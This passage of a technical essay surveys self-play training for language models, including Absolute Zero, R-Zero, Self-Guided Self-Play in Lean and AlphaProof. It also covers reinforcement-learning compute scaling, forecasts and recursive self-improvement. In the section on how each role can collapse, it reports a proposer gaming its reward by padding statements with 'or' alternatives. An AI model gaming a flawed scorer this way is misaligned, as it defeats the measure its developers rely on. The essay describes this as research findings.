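4. The solver earns a reward for correct answers. If it solves a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer earns $1-\bar r$, or nothing if $\bar r$ is 0 or 1.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

When the solver has to write the missing program, it sees half of the input–output pairs and a short description. Its program must also work on the other half, which makes it harder to pass by listing the known answers.

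The process started from one trivial program that returns its input. A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. This training used no human-written problems, but the model had already learned from plenty of human text and code in pretraining. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks similar to the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

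Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python as well. They made two copies of a model and trained them in turn on mathematics questions in ordinary language. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers agree with it, the proposer earns

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

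The two rewards favour different problems. A problem the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.9 in Absolute Zero, while 10% agreement would earn only 0.2 in R-Zero. This choice may not matter much, since Absolute Zero's final accuracy fell by only 2% when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave it a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate. A more important difference is that R-Zero's $\hat p$ measures agreement instead of correctness. An ambiguous question can produce scattered answers just as a hard one can, which is one reason Huang and colleagues discard questions with very low agreement.

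### What happened in longer runs

R-Zero improved every model at first, then made it worse. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Rounds of training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

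Most of the gain came in the first round, and the largest model went longest without declining. All three models finished well above where they started. The middle model's partial recovery in the last round suggests that changes of about a point may be noise.

One likely cause is that the majority answer became less reliable. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The questions became harder, as intended, with the solver from the first round scoring 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. But the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. By the third round, more than a third of the answers the solver trained on were wrong.

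Wrong answers cannot be the only cause of these limits, because Chae and colleagues also found limits in Absolute Zero, which has a reliable checker. The trained models beat the original ones when both had a few attempts per problem but did worse when both had many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The trained models' answers also became less varied. Chae and colleagues also argue formally that the solver can never reach a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. This matters little in practice, because the solutions a model fails to find have very low probability rather than zero.

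Variety in the questions mattered as well. Without the penalty for similar questions, R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 instead of 49.1. Removing the filter on agreement had a smaller effect, lowering the score to 47.4. R-Zero was still useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. The same model scored 2.35 points higher when it trained with R-Zero first than when it trained on those problems alone.

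The benefit of training the proposer varied. In R-Zero, using an untrained proposer cost the 4-billion-parameter model about 5 points on the mathematics benchmarks, and an 8-billion-parameter model less than 2. When Zhao and colleagues trained Absolute Zero only as a solver, the average score of one model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, replaced the proposer's training with selection. Suppose that a proposer earns a reward $r(x)$ for problem $x$ and pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from its original distribution $q_0$. The best distribution is then

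$$q(x)\propto q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

They have a frozen model write and alter problems instead of training a proposer towards $q$, and a selection rule keeps the problems in roughly these proportions as the solver changes. This was competitive with R-Zero in less than half the training time. But if the frozen model almost never writes a certain kind of problem, $q_0(x)$ is close to zero for those problems and the rule has almost none to select.

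### Giving the proposer a target

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (April 2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues blame many of the plateaus on rewards based only on difficulty. A problem can be hard without helping the solver with anything else. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from a fixed list of unsolved problems and has the proposer generate stepping stones towards them.

The list contained 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, the language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Bailey and colleagues removed statements that other provers solved easily, statements whose opposite a prover could prove, and statements that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove. All three roles started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. One round worked as follows:

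1. For each target not yet solved, the proposer reads it and writes a simpler, related statement.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A third copy of the model, the guide, rates each new statement for its relevance to the target (0 to 5), the complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant assumptions (0 or 1).
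4. The solver trains on correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
5. The proposer trains on the product of two rewards, $R_{\text{solve}}\cdot R_{\text{guide}}$.

If the solver proves a new statement in a share $s$ of its attempts, then

$$R_{\text{solve}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch,}\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

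$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the second reward zero. For example, a statement that the solver proves twice in eight attempts, with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions, earns $0.75\times6=4.5$ out of a possible 7. If its conclusion were a tangle of unrelated alternatives, it would earn nothing, however well its difficulty suited the solver.

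The guide itself is never trained, and its standards came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long test run and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw.

They ran their method much longer than earlier researchers ran theirs, making more than 230 passes through the targets and generating over 6 billion tokens. They measured progress by the share of targets solved at least once so far. This share cannot fall, and it covers the problems used in training, so it measures what the whole loop can prove rather than how well the final model handles new mathematics.

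The baseline was the best of three reinforcement learning methods, each tuned for this set. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the baseline's fitted asymptote within 80 rounds, and its own asymptote was 7% higher. After about 200 rounds, it had solved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target by then, so the result is less surprising than the difference in size suggests. But attempts alone do not explain it, because the method also beat repeated sampling from the untrained model.

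The baseline reinforcement learning run never solved 1,346 of the targets, about 40%. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost a tenth of these, or roughly 130, and made steady progress on them from the beginning. The comparison somewhat favours self-play, which ran for 8 million attempts while the baseline stopped at 4 million. The baseline's score on this subset is also zero by definition, though a second run of it would probably have solved some of these targets by chance.

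Bailey and colleagues also examined the last 300 targets the solver proved. As it came closer to proving a target, more of the statements written for that target were suitable for training. Useful stepping stones would produce this pattern, but a solver that was simply improving at everything would produce a similar one.

The fitted curve still puts the method's ceiling at 67.1% of the targets. The test may account for some of that limit. GPT-5 mini had removed about a third of the 5,000 statements it screened, so unprovable statements were common, and any it missed would always count as failures. Bailey and colleagues tested only one model size, and they expect harder targets to need a guide that learns during training.

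### How each role can collapse

Bailey and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out what kept the run going. Without access to the targets or a guide, the proposer produced many statements that were difficult for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than it did with reinforcement learning alone.

When the proposer was given the targets but no guide, its problems deteriorated more slowly. At around 4 million attempts, it started to produce many more provable statements, most with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of such "or" statements rose above 80%, versus under 10% among the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Since an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is, adding alternatives may be an easy way to adjust the difficulty without adding useful mathematics. With the guide, the proposer wrote a late problem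 that added an assumption about the order of the side lengths to a theorem about triangles. Proving that theorem case by case requires this assumption.

This is another case of over-optimising against a flawed scorer, even though the proof checker is reliable. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not whether the statement was worth proving.

The guide's benefit was modest, however. Without it, the fitted asymptote was 65.5% instead of 67.1%. That gap is barely larger than the uncertainty of a single fit. When the main run's curve was refitted to random halves of its data, the asymptote varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered it by 1.6%. Better evidence that the guide helps is that the version with it had solved more targets at every stage of training.

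A frozen proposer could not drift towards bad problems, but it still failed because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, leaving fewer that were suitable for training. The method then became ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. It still beat the baseline and the version whose proposer never saw the targets, but did worse than the full method and the version that lacked only the guide.

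The solver can cause a plateau too, by losing variety. Reinforcement learning can favour one correct approach over another simply because the model already uses it more. Take a simplified model in which strategy $i$ has probability $p_i\propto e^{\theta_i}$, and REINFORCE adjusts the scores $\theta_i$. If strategies 1 and 2 both always work, and $p$ is the total chance of success, then on average

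$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\;\propto\;(p_1-p_2)(1-p).$$

The more common strategy's lead keeps growing until the model always succeeds. Losing the other strategy does no harm on this problem, but the next problem may require it.

When the solver's attempts lose variety, the proposer also has little reward to learn from. If a solver tries two approaches equally often and only one works, eight attempts give a mixture of successes and failures 99% of the time. If it settles on a single approach, all eight succeed or all eight fail, and the proposer gets no reward either way. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, the loss that had raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, the proposer stopped learning, and the ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

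Bailey and colleagues' loss excludes problems that the solver already proves more than half the time. Used alone, it still reduced variety, but more slowly than CISPO. Combined with new problems from the proposer, it kept variety stable, perhaps because those problems kept requiring different proofs. Bailey and colleagues do not rule out CISPO, but think it would need an extra reward for variety or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

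Chae and colleagues' results for Absolute Zero only partly fit this picture. Variety fell even though the proposer kept supplying harder problems, and it fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen. Chae and colleagues suggest that training one model as both proposer and solver doubles the pressure on it. Bailey and colleagues trained separate copies, which may partly explain why their solver kept its variety.

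### Practising on variants of a single problem

A proposer can also help with just one problem. DeepMind did this with AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and searches for proofs in Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof's general training began with about a million problems in ordinary language, which a version of Gemini translated into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. The translations did not have to be accurate, because even a mistranslated problem is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The network then trained on each verified proof.

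For a problem it still could not solve, AlphaProof started a second round of training on that problem and variants of it. The network may prove some of the variants even while the original problem is too hard, and learn techniques that the original also requires. It then makes a better first guess when it tries the original again. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

AlphaProof kept practicing on variants of the problems during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, which brought DeepMind's score to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so practicing on variants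 does not always lead to a solution to the original problem.

According to Bailey and colleagues, the model that writes AlphaProof's variants is fixed, like the frozen proposer that stopped producing useful problems in their experiment. This may matter less for AlphaProof, because its proposer needs to supply useful variants only until one problem is solved, while the proposer in their experiment had to serve thousands of targets for hundreds of rounds. Harder targets would need longer practice, which would make a fixed proposer more of a limitation.

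Formal provers also take much less compute to train than they used to. *NanoProof*, an open system from October 2026, proved 50.8% of the competition-style problems in MiniF2F within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. That makes it practical to repeat such experiments at several compute levels, as a scaling law requires.

### Would running the loop longer help?

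In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) studied how much a model can teach itself from 11 physics textbooks. They tested it on 88 difficult textbook problems, removed from the training material, and on 90 olympiad problems. They also tracked Qwen3-8B's score as compute increased under five self-improvement methods. The score is the share of the textbook problems' 109 parts that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, and it started at 29%.

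| Method | How it works | GPU-hours | Score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonito | Turns textbook passages into exercises and trains on them | 8 | Stayed at 24–30%, ended at 28% |
| ACE | Collects formulas and strategies to add to the prompt | 63 | About 40% after 8.5 hours, then 38–41% |
| Intuitor | Rewards answers in which the model is confident | 106 | Peaked at 42% after 75 hours, ended at 38% |
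| GEPA | Repeatedly rewrites the prompt | 113 | 44% after 30.5 hours, then flat |
| R-Zero | Trains a proposer and a solver | 614 | Peaked near 42% after 495 hours, ended at 39% |

The most expensive method did not perform best, and all of them had stopped improving by the end. The best method, GEPA, fully solved only 7% of the olympiad problems, although the untrained model could solve all of them when given hints based on the textbooks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the textbooks contain what the model needs, and that progress will require changing the loop rather than running it longer.

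The hints make the first part of that conclusion look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues kept only olympiad problems that the model could solve with the hints, so the 100% results from that selection. With hints from a second model, it solved 62%. The model that wrote the original hints was also stronger and had seen the solutions. Its hints named the relevant concepts and formulas and the order to use them in, and working that out is a large part of solving an olympiad problem.

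The compute curves are also too short and noisy to show what happens in general. R-Zero improved for about the first 80% of its run, and its final drop of around 3 points is smaller than the 5.3-point standard deviation between repeated tests of the trained model. Only ACE's curve averages several runs. ACE and GEPA change the prompt but not the network, so they cannot build up skill through repeated distillation. R-Zero, the only method with a proposer, ran for three rounds. Even its 614 GPU-hours are less than 1% of the 100,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for their longest run, although the hardware differed.

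The results may also differ for larger models. All five curves come from a model with 8 billion parameters, while Absolute Zero gave larger models bigger gains and R-Zero's decline came later in larger models. Chen and colleagues tested three prompt-based methods on Claude Opus 4.7, which already solved 66% of the textbook parts in one attempt. All three lowered that score, and the best raised its score on olympiad parts by only 1.4 points. But this was a single test that didn't train the network, so it doesn't show whether a proposer could help a model that strong.

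Self-Guided Self-Play supports the call for a different loop, since targets and a guide took a small model past the ceiling of reinforcement learning. It also shows that comparisons between loops depend on run length. The method initially trailed an earlier self-play prover and overtook it only after about a million attempts, and the damage from removing the guide became obvious only at around 4 million.

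## What continued gains would cost, and what a missing ceiling implies for forecasts

Leading AI companies train with far more compute than the experiments described so far used, but they publish little about it. In the few curves they have released, reinforcement learning on checked answers keeps improving frontier models, but each gain of the same size takes more compute than the last. A forecast therefore depends on how much compute developers can afford as well as on whether a ceiling exists.

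### What OpenAI's curves imply

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for inference, when the model is answering. Both show roughly straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis that covers a hundredfold increase.

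Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the slopes. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord's estimates amount to

$$\text{score}\approx a+30\log_{10}I+15\log_{10}R,$$

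where the score is in percentage points, $I$ is the inference compute per answer, $R$ is the reinforcement learning compute and $a$ is a constant. Ten times more reinforcement learning is then worth about three times more inference, because $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$.

A later OpenAI chart fits the same rule. It plots scores for o1 over a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning and for its successor, o3, over a further tenfold increase, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%. In another chart, which compares the two models at different answer lengths, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens after ten times as much reinforcement learning.

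These figures also give a rough exponent for strength. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16. If that takes 10,000 times the compute, the exponent is $\log_{10}16/4\approx0.30$, or 120 Elo points per tenfold increase. The longer o1 and o3 curve gives 0.33. Both are well below the 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, but the comparison is loose because the slope also depends on the test.

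Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helped the first reasoning models mostly by making longer answers useful. At a fixed answer length, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.6, the non-reasoning model it probably came from. Most of the improvement came from Sonnet 3.7's ability to make good use of answers about 30 times as long, and users have to pay for the extra tokens each time the model generates such an answer.

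### The price of the next tenfold increase

Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute at first because it started from such a small amount. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds to a developer's total training compute if pretraining stays the same. The first and third steps are Ord's examples.

| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
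|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2× |

Each step improves performance by the same amount, about as much as tripling inference compute would. A company that only wants to match its previous performance could therefore cut inference compute by two thirds. The first step adds 0.09 units of training compute, where one unit is the compute used for pretraining, so it reduces total compute if the company would otherwise use more than about 0.14 units to answer users over the model's lifetime. For the third step, which adds 9 units, that threshold is 13.5 units.

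A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company was already spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point. By his estimate, reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold by then, while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply total costs by about a million. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from increasing reinforcement learning compute by another 10 or 100 times, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

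He also estimated what it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Citing Jones's Hex experiments and a study by Epoch AI, he equated 100 times more training with about 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, matching that step would take a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every GPU in a 200,000-GPU data centre with five more data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

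This last estimate is very uncertain. In Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training would replace 225 times more search, not 1,000. Squaring 225 gives a factor of about 50,000, a twentieth of Ord's figure but still far too expensive for any developer today.

### How far to trust the rule

All the training curves behind Ord's estimate come from one company and one competition. He argues that other companies are unlikely to scale much better, because their models perform about as well as OpenAI's. But companies could reach similar performance with different mixtures of pretraining, reinforcement learning and data. Ord expects the straight lines to be the middle of a larger S-curve, so the slope may not last.

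Comparisons between releases are even harder to interpret. GPT-5 matched o3 on two benchmarks with about a third of the tokens, which Ord considers consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though he had no published figure for that increase. A better base model, better training problems or a better algorithm could also have reduced token use, in which case the benefit of reinforcement learning compute alone would be smaller than his rule implies.

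Another objection is that the search-and-distil loop can turn inference into training data. If a developer spent a million tokens of search on each of 100,000 problems, the total would be 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of the 2 trillion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek generated while training R1. If a model could fully absorb what those searches found, the developer would pay for them once and users would benefit on every later question.

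This objection is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning already samples many answers and trains on how they are graded. The slope of OpenAI's training curve therefore already reflects, in part, the returns from training a model on its own search results. Much deeper search on each problem might give a better slope, but no frontier company has published that comparison.

Training can also reduce the amount of inference a model needs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes rewarding correct answers while penalising long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again. Longer thinking therefore does not always raise inference costs permanently. Inference is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch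 Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

### When reasoning training meets the limit on total compute

Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025 by comparing growth rates. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which appeared four months apart, while compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Compute for reasoning training could grow faster than total training compute only while it remained a small share of the total.

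Epoch AI had little information about how small that part was. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model, while the largest training runs exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP. If a developer started at R1's level and scaled up reasoning training tenfold every four months, it would catch up with total training compute, itself growing fourfold a year, after about 11 months. From then on, reasoning training could grow no faster than the total.

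Some models seemed to need much less compute for reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much for it as for pretraining, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. But both had first trained on solutions written by other reasoning models, a form of distillation that gave them the benefit of those models' reinforcement learning. Their low figures are therefore weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

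Epoch AI named other possible limits. Developers might run out of suitable problems, and the skills might not transfer beyond mathematics and programming. Companies may also need many experiments to find a training recipe that works, which can cost far more than the final training run. But if most of the progress had come from better data and algorithms, it could continue after compute growth slowed.

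### What happened in 2026

Several measures show faster progress in 2026, which neither Ord's nor Epoch AI's argument led readers to expect. In a later analysis, Epoch AI tested whether four measures of AI capability had changed pace since 2023. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: an index of mathematics benchmarks, the length of task that AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a common scale, as Ho and colleagues did. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

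It is unclear from the analysis how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because developers began using more inference, more reinforcement learning and other new methods at about the same time. The exact rate is also uncertain, since other accelerating curves fitted each individual measure well. Compute could also have played a part. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the large improvement in Anthropic's Mythos model may reflect an unusually big increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating.

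Meta's charts for Muse Spark provide a more direct test because they track one model through reinforcement learning. On the training problems, the shares solved in one attempt and within 16 attempts both grew log-linearly. Accuracy on a separate set of problems also rose smoothly. These curves show no sign of a ceiling, and the rising share solved within 16 attempts suggests that the model did not become more reliable by losing useful variety.

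Meta measured compute in training steps. A step takes more compute when answers are long and less after the model learns to shorten them, so a trend that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight when plotted against FLOP. The log-linear results also come from problems the model was training on. The charts therefore support continued gains at the frontier but don't show how much compute those gains require.

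The 2026 record so far is evidence against a general slowdown, but it does not refute Ord's slope. Progress could speed up even if reinforcement learning compute improves performance as little as he estimates, as long as developers improve other parts of the recipe quickly enough.

### From exponents to dates

If strength follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, the time until a system has odds of $K$ to 1 against its present self is

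$$t=\frac{\log K}{\alpha\log g}.$$

Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a lead of 400 Elo points.

The growth rate of compute matters as much as the exponent. Epoch AI's 2025 figure was fourfold a year. In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues used illustrative factors of 1.36 for hardware and 3.0 for spending, which multiply to nearly the same rate, about 4.1. With their factor of 2.8 for better algorithms, effective compute grows about 11.4-fold a year. The table adds a slower case, in which compute doubles each year.

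| Exponent $\alpha$ | Compute needed for 10-to-1 odds | Years at 2× a year | At 4× | At 11.4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (from OpenAI's AIME curves) | 2,150× | 11.1 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.55 (Connect Four and Pentago) | 66× | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.25 (close to Hex) | 6.3× | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Every cell in the table assumes a power law with no ceiling, yet the time needed to reach the same milestone ranges from less than a year to more than a decade. Halving the exponent doubles the wait. The steeper slope that Jones found in Hex with a single rating opponent would bring the date forward by only a little over two months at fourfold growth.

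A constant growth rate is also a strong assumption. If compute grows fourfold a year for two years and then only doubles annually because power or money runs short, the wait at an exponent of 0.55 lengthens from 3.0 to 4.0 years. Even at a steady fourfold a year, compute would take about ten years to grow a millionfold, so Ord's equivalent of one GPT generation would be about a decade away if it had to come from reinforcement learning compute alone.

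Tan and colleagues generally found steeper exponents in larger models, but this advantage levels off in their fitted law. A forecast should therefore not assume that the exponent will keep rising as models grow.

### What a missing ceiling leaves open

An AI beating its present version is a milestone with no obvious practical meaning. To predict when AI could do a particular job, a forecaster also needs to know whether the scale used to measure these gains applies to that job and, if so, how difficult the job is on that scale.

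Problems may get harder as models improve. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem equal its strength divided by the problem's difficulty. If strength scales as compute to the power 0.55 and compute quadruples each year, strength grows 2.1 times a year. The success rate then stays flat if the problems people care about also become 2.1 times as hard each year. With an exponent of 0.30, they need to become only 1.5 times as hard. Board games show the same effect, since each extra row on a Hex board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

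This matters in research, where the problems get harder as workers solve the easier ones. The rate of discovery could then stay constant or fall even if the scaling law continued to hold. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as translating a standard contract, the same law would eventually bring the success rate close to 100%.

Tasks without a reliable checker are a separate difficulty. Most of the curves in mathematics and programming measure improvement on tasks that can be checked with a program or an answer key. Suppose a project has one part that a computer can check and another that depends on judgement. If the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each part, and the two are independent, it completes 25% of projects. Raising success on the checkable part to 99% brings the total to just under 50%, and further training on that part can hardly improve it. A scaling law may therefore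 predict progress on the checkable part accurately even when the share of completed projects barely changes.

The second part will also improve if skills learned on checkable problems carry over to judgement, or if a better model can serve as a better checker. Epoch AI considered this kind of transfer highly uncertain in 2025, and results from mathematics alone cannot show whether it happens.

### Three shapes for a forecast

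The simplest forecast extends a power law indefinitely. A more cautious one assumes that progress will approach an asymptote. Early data may fit both, as in the earlier example of two saturating curves with different ceilings. But when one method's curve flattens, developers may find a new method with a higher ceiling, and progress would then follow a series of saturating curves.

A made-up example shows how far these forecasts diverge. Compute grows fourfold a year, and every curve starts with a slope of 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. The saturating curve is

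$$G(C)=500\,\big(1-C^{-0.19}\big),$$

where $G$ is the gain in Elo points and $C$ is compute relative to today. It can never add more than 500 points. In the last column, a new method arrives every two years, restores the original slope and opens another 500 points above the level already reached.

| Years from now | Power law | One saturating curve | New curve every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
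| 1 | 132 | 116 | 116 |
| 2 | 265 | 206 | 206 |
| 5 | 662 | 367 | 528 |
| 10 | 1,325 | 465 | 1,028 |

After one year, the power law gives 16 points more than the single saturating curve, which would change an expected score by about 2 percentage points. After ten years, the gap is 860 points. If new methods arrived every year instead, their total after ten years would be 1,164 points, and the sequence would look almost like a straight line. If only one new method arrived, the total would be about 650 points.

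The record most closely resembles the series. Epoch AI finds that recent progress is best described by a jump and a steeper trend when reasoning models arrived. KataGo's developers repeatedly overcame slow periods by changing the network or the training, and ceilings in language model experiments moved when researchers changed the training recipe. Meta reports that better pretraining methods let it match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold saving is equivalent to about 20 months of growth.

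A sequence of curves, one for each new method, is also the hardest shape to forecast. The compute needed for further gains from the current method may be predictable, but its curve doesn't show when the next method will arrive. New methods may come more slowly than in the past as the easier ideas run out, or faster if AI systems begin to invent them.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself, and the better version is also better at making further improvements. The search-and-distil loop partly fits this description, because a stronger network makes the search stronger. But people usually choose the network architecture, the training algorithm, the checker and the problems, and the loop changes only the network's parameters. An AI system that does AI research could change all of those choices.

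In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) likewise warns that repeated optimisation alone is not recursive improvement. Wen reports that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Researchers have not yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

Whether such a process accelerates depends on how the gain from one round compares with the gain from the last. Suppose the first round adds one unit and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the round before. After $n$ rounds the total is

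$$1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1}=\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}\qquad(r\neq1).$$

After 20 rounds, the total is 8.8 units if $r=0.9$, 20 if $r=1$, and 57 if $r=1.1$. The total can never exceed 10 if $r=0.9$, but it grows exponentially if $r=1.1$. The first few rounds would look much the same in all three cases.

Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what would happen if companies used inference inside their training programmes instead of only to serve customers. He raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification, a version of the search-and-distil loop. His later analysis of OpenAI's curves is much more pessimistic about how much more compute can improve models. The two positions are compatible, since an iterated loop could in principle work and still be too expensive at the measured slope. Ord's fear that developers are losing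 the ability to turn compute into intelligence would be wrong if distilling deeper searches took much less compute than those curves suggest.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will become central to building their successors but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He argues that a runaway process needs models that can keep improving themselves, gains that grow from one generation to the next, and no added friction. He expects friction to prevent it, because agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Adding agents and compute also produces more repetition and waste. In the formula above, he is in effect predicting that $r$ will stay near 1.

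Lambert's comparison with writing is less convincing. He thinks models have mostly stopped improving as writers because readers' preferences conflict, and that research will level off because its goals and possible approaches are too broad. But research offers more objective feedback than writing, and a broad range of approaches also leaves more to find. Whether progress plateaus would depend on how well a model can choose among experiments, which researchers can measure.

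In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said models might master everything people put into a benchmark or training environment without generalising to real work. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

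John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who co-founded OpenAI, pointed to bottlenecks. Models may keep improving while people remain limited by the tasks where the models have poor judgement or cannot check their own work. A standard formula for speed-ups makes the point concrete. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If writing code takes 80% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes only 4.8 times as fast. To go much further, AI has to take over the remaining 20%.

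Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said the answer depends on how far the current recipe, transformers with reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the recipe were already near the optimum, even huge numbers of AI systems doing research would have little left to find, though many people expect them to overcome every other bottleneck. If it were far away, they would have room for large gains but might need to discover a very different recipe first.

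All three were answering a question about how progress might disappoint, so their answers are not forecasts. They also describe different uncertainties. Researchers could check Millidge's worry with better tests of real work, and Schulman's with records of researchers' time. O'Neill's question is harder to test because nobody knows how good the best possible learner would be.

### How AI research could change the loop

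AI researchers could affect the search-and-distil loop by designing a better search or training algorithm, or by building the practice problems. The pseudonymous essay *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that pay experts to turn professional tasks, such as a cross-border buyout, into simulated workplaces with documents and criteria for success. AI agents can speed up this work, starting with the interviews in which experts explain what they do. A better model would then help create the next model's training problems, easing a shortage that limits the loop today.

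*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an experiment that tested whether agents can invent a better form of self-distillation. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new training technique. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published method the models had not seen, which teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes.

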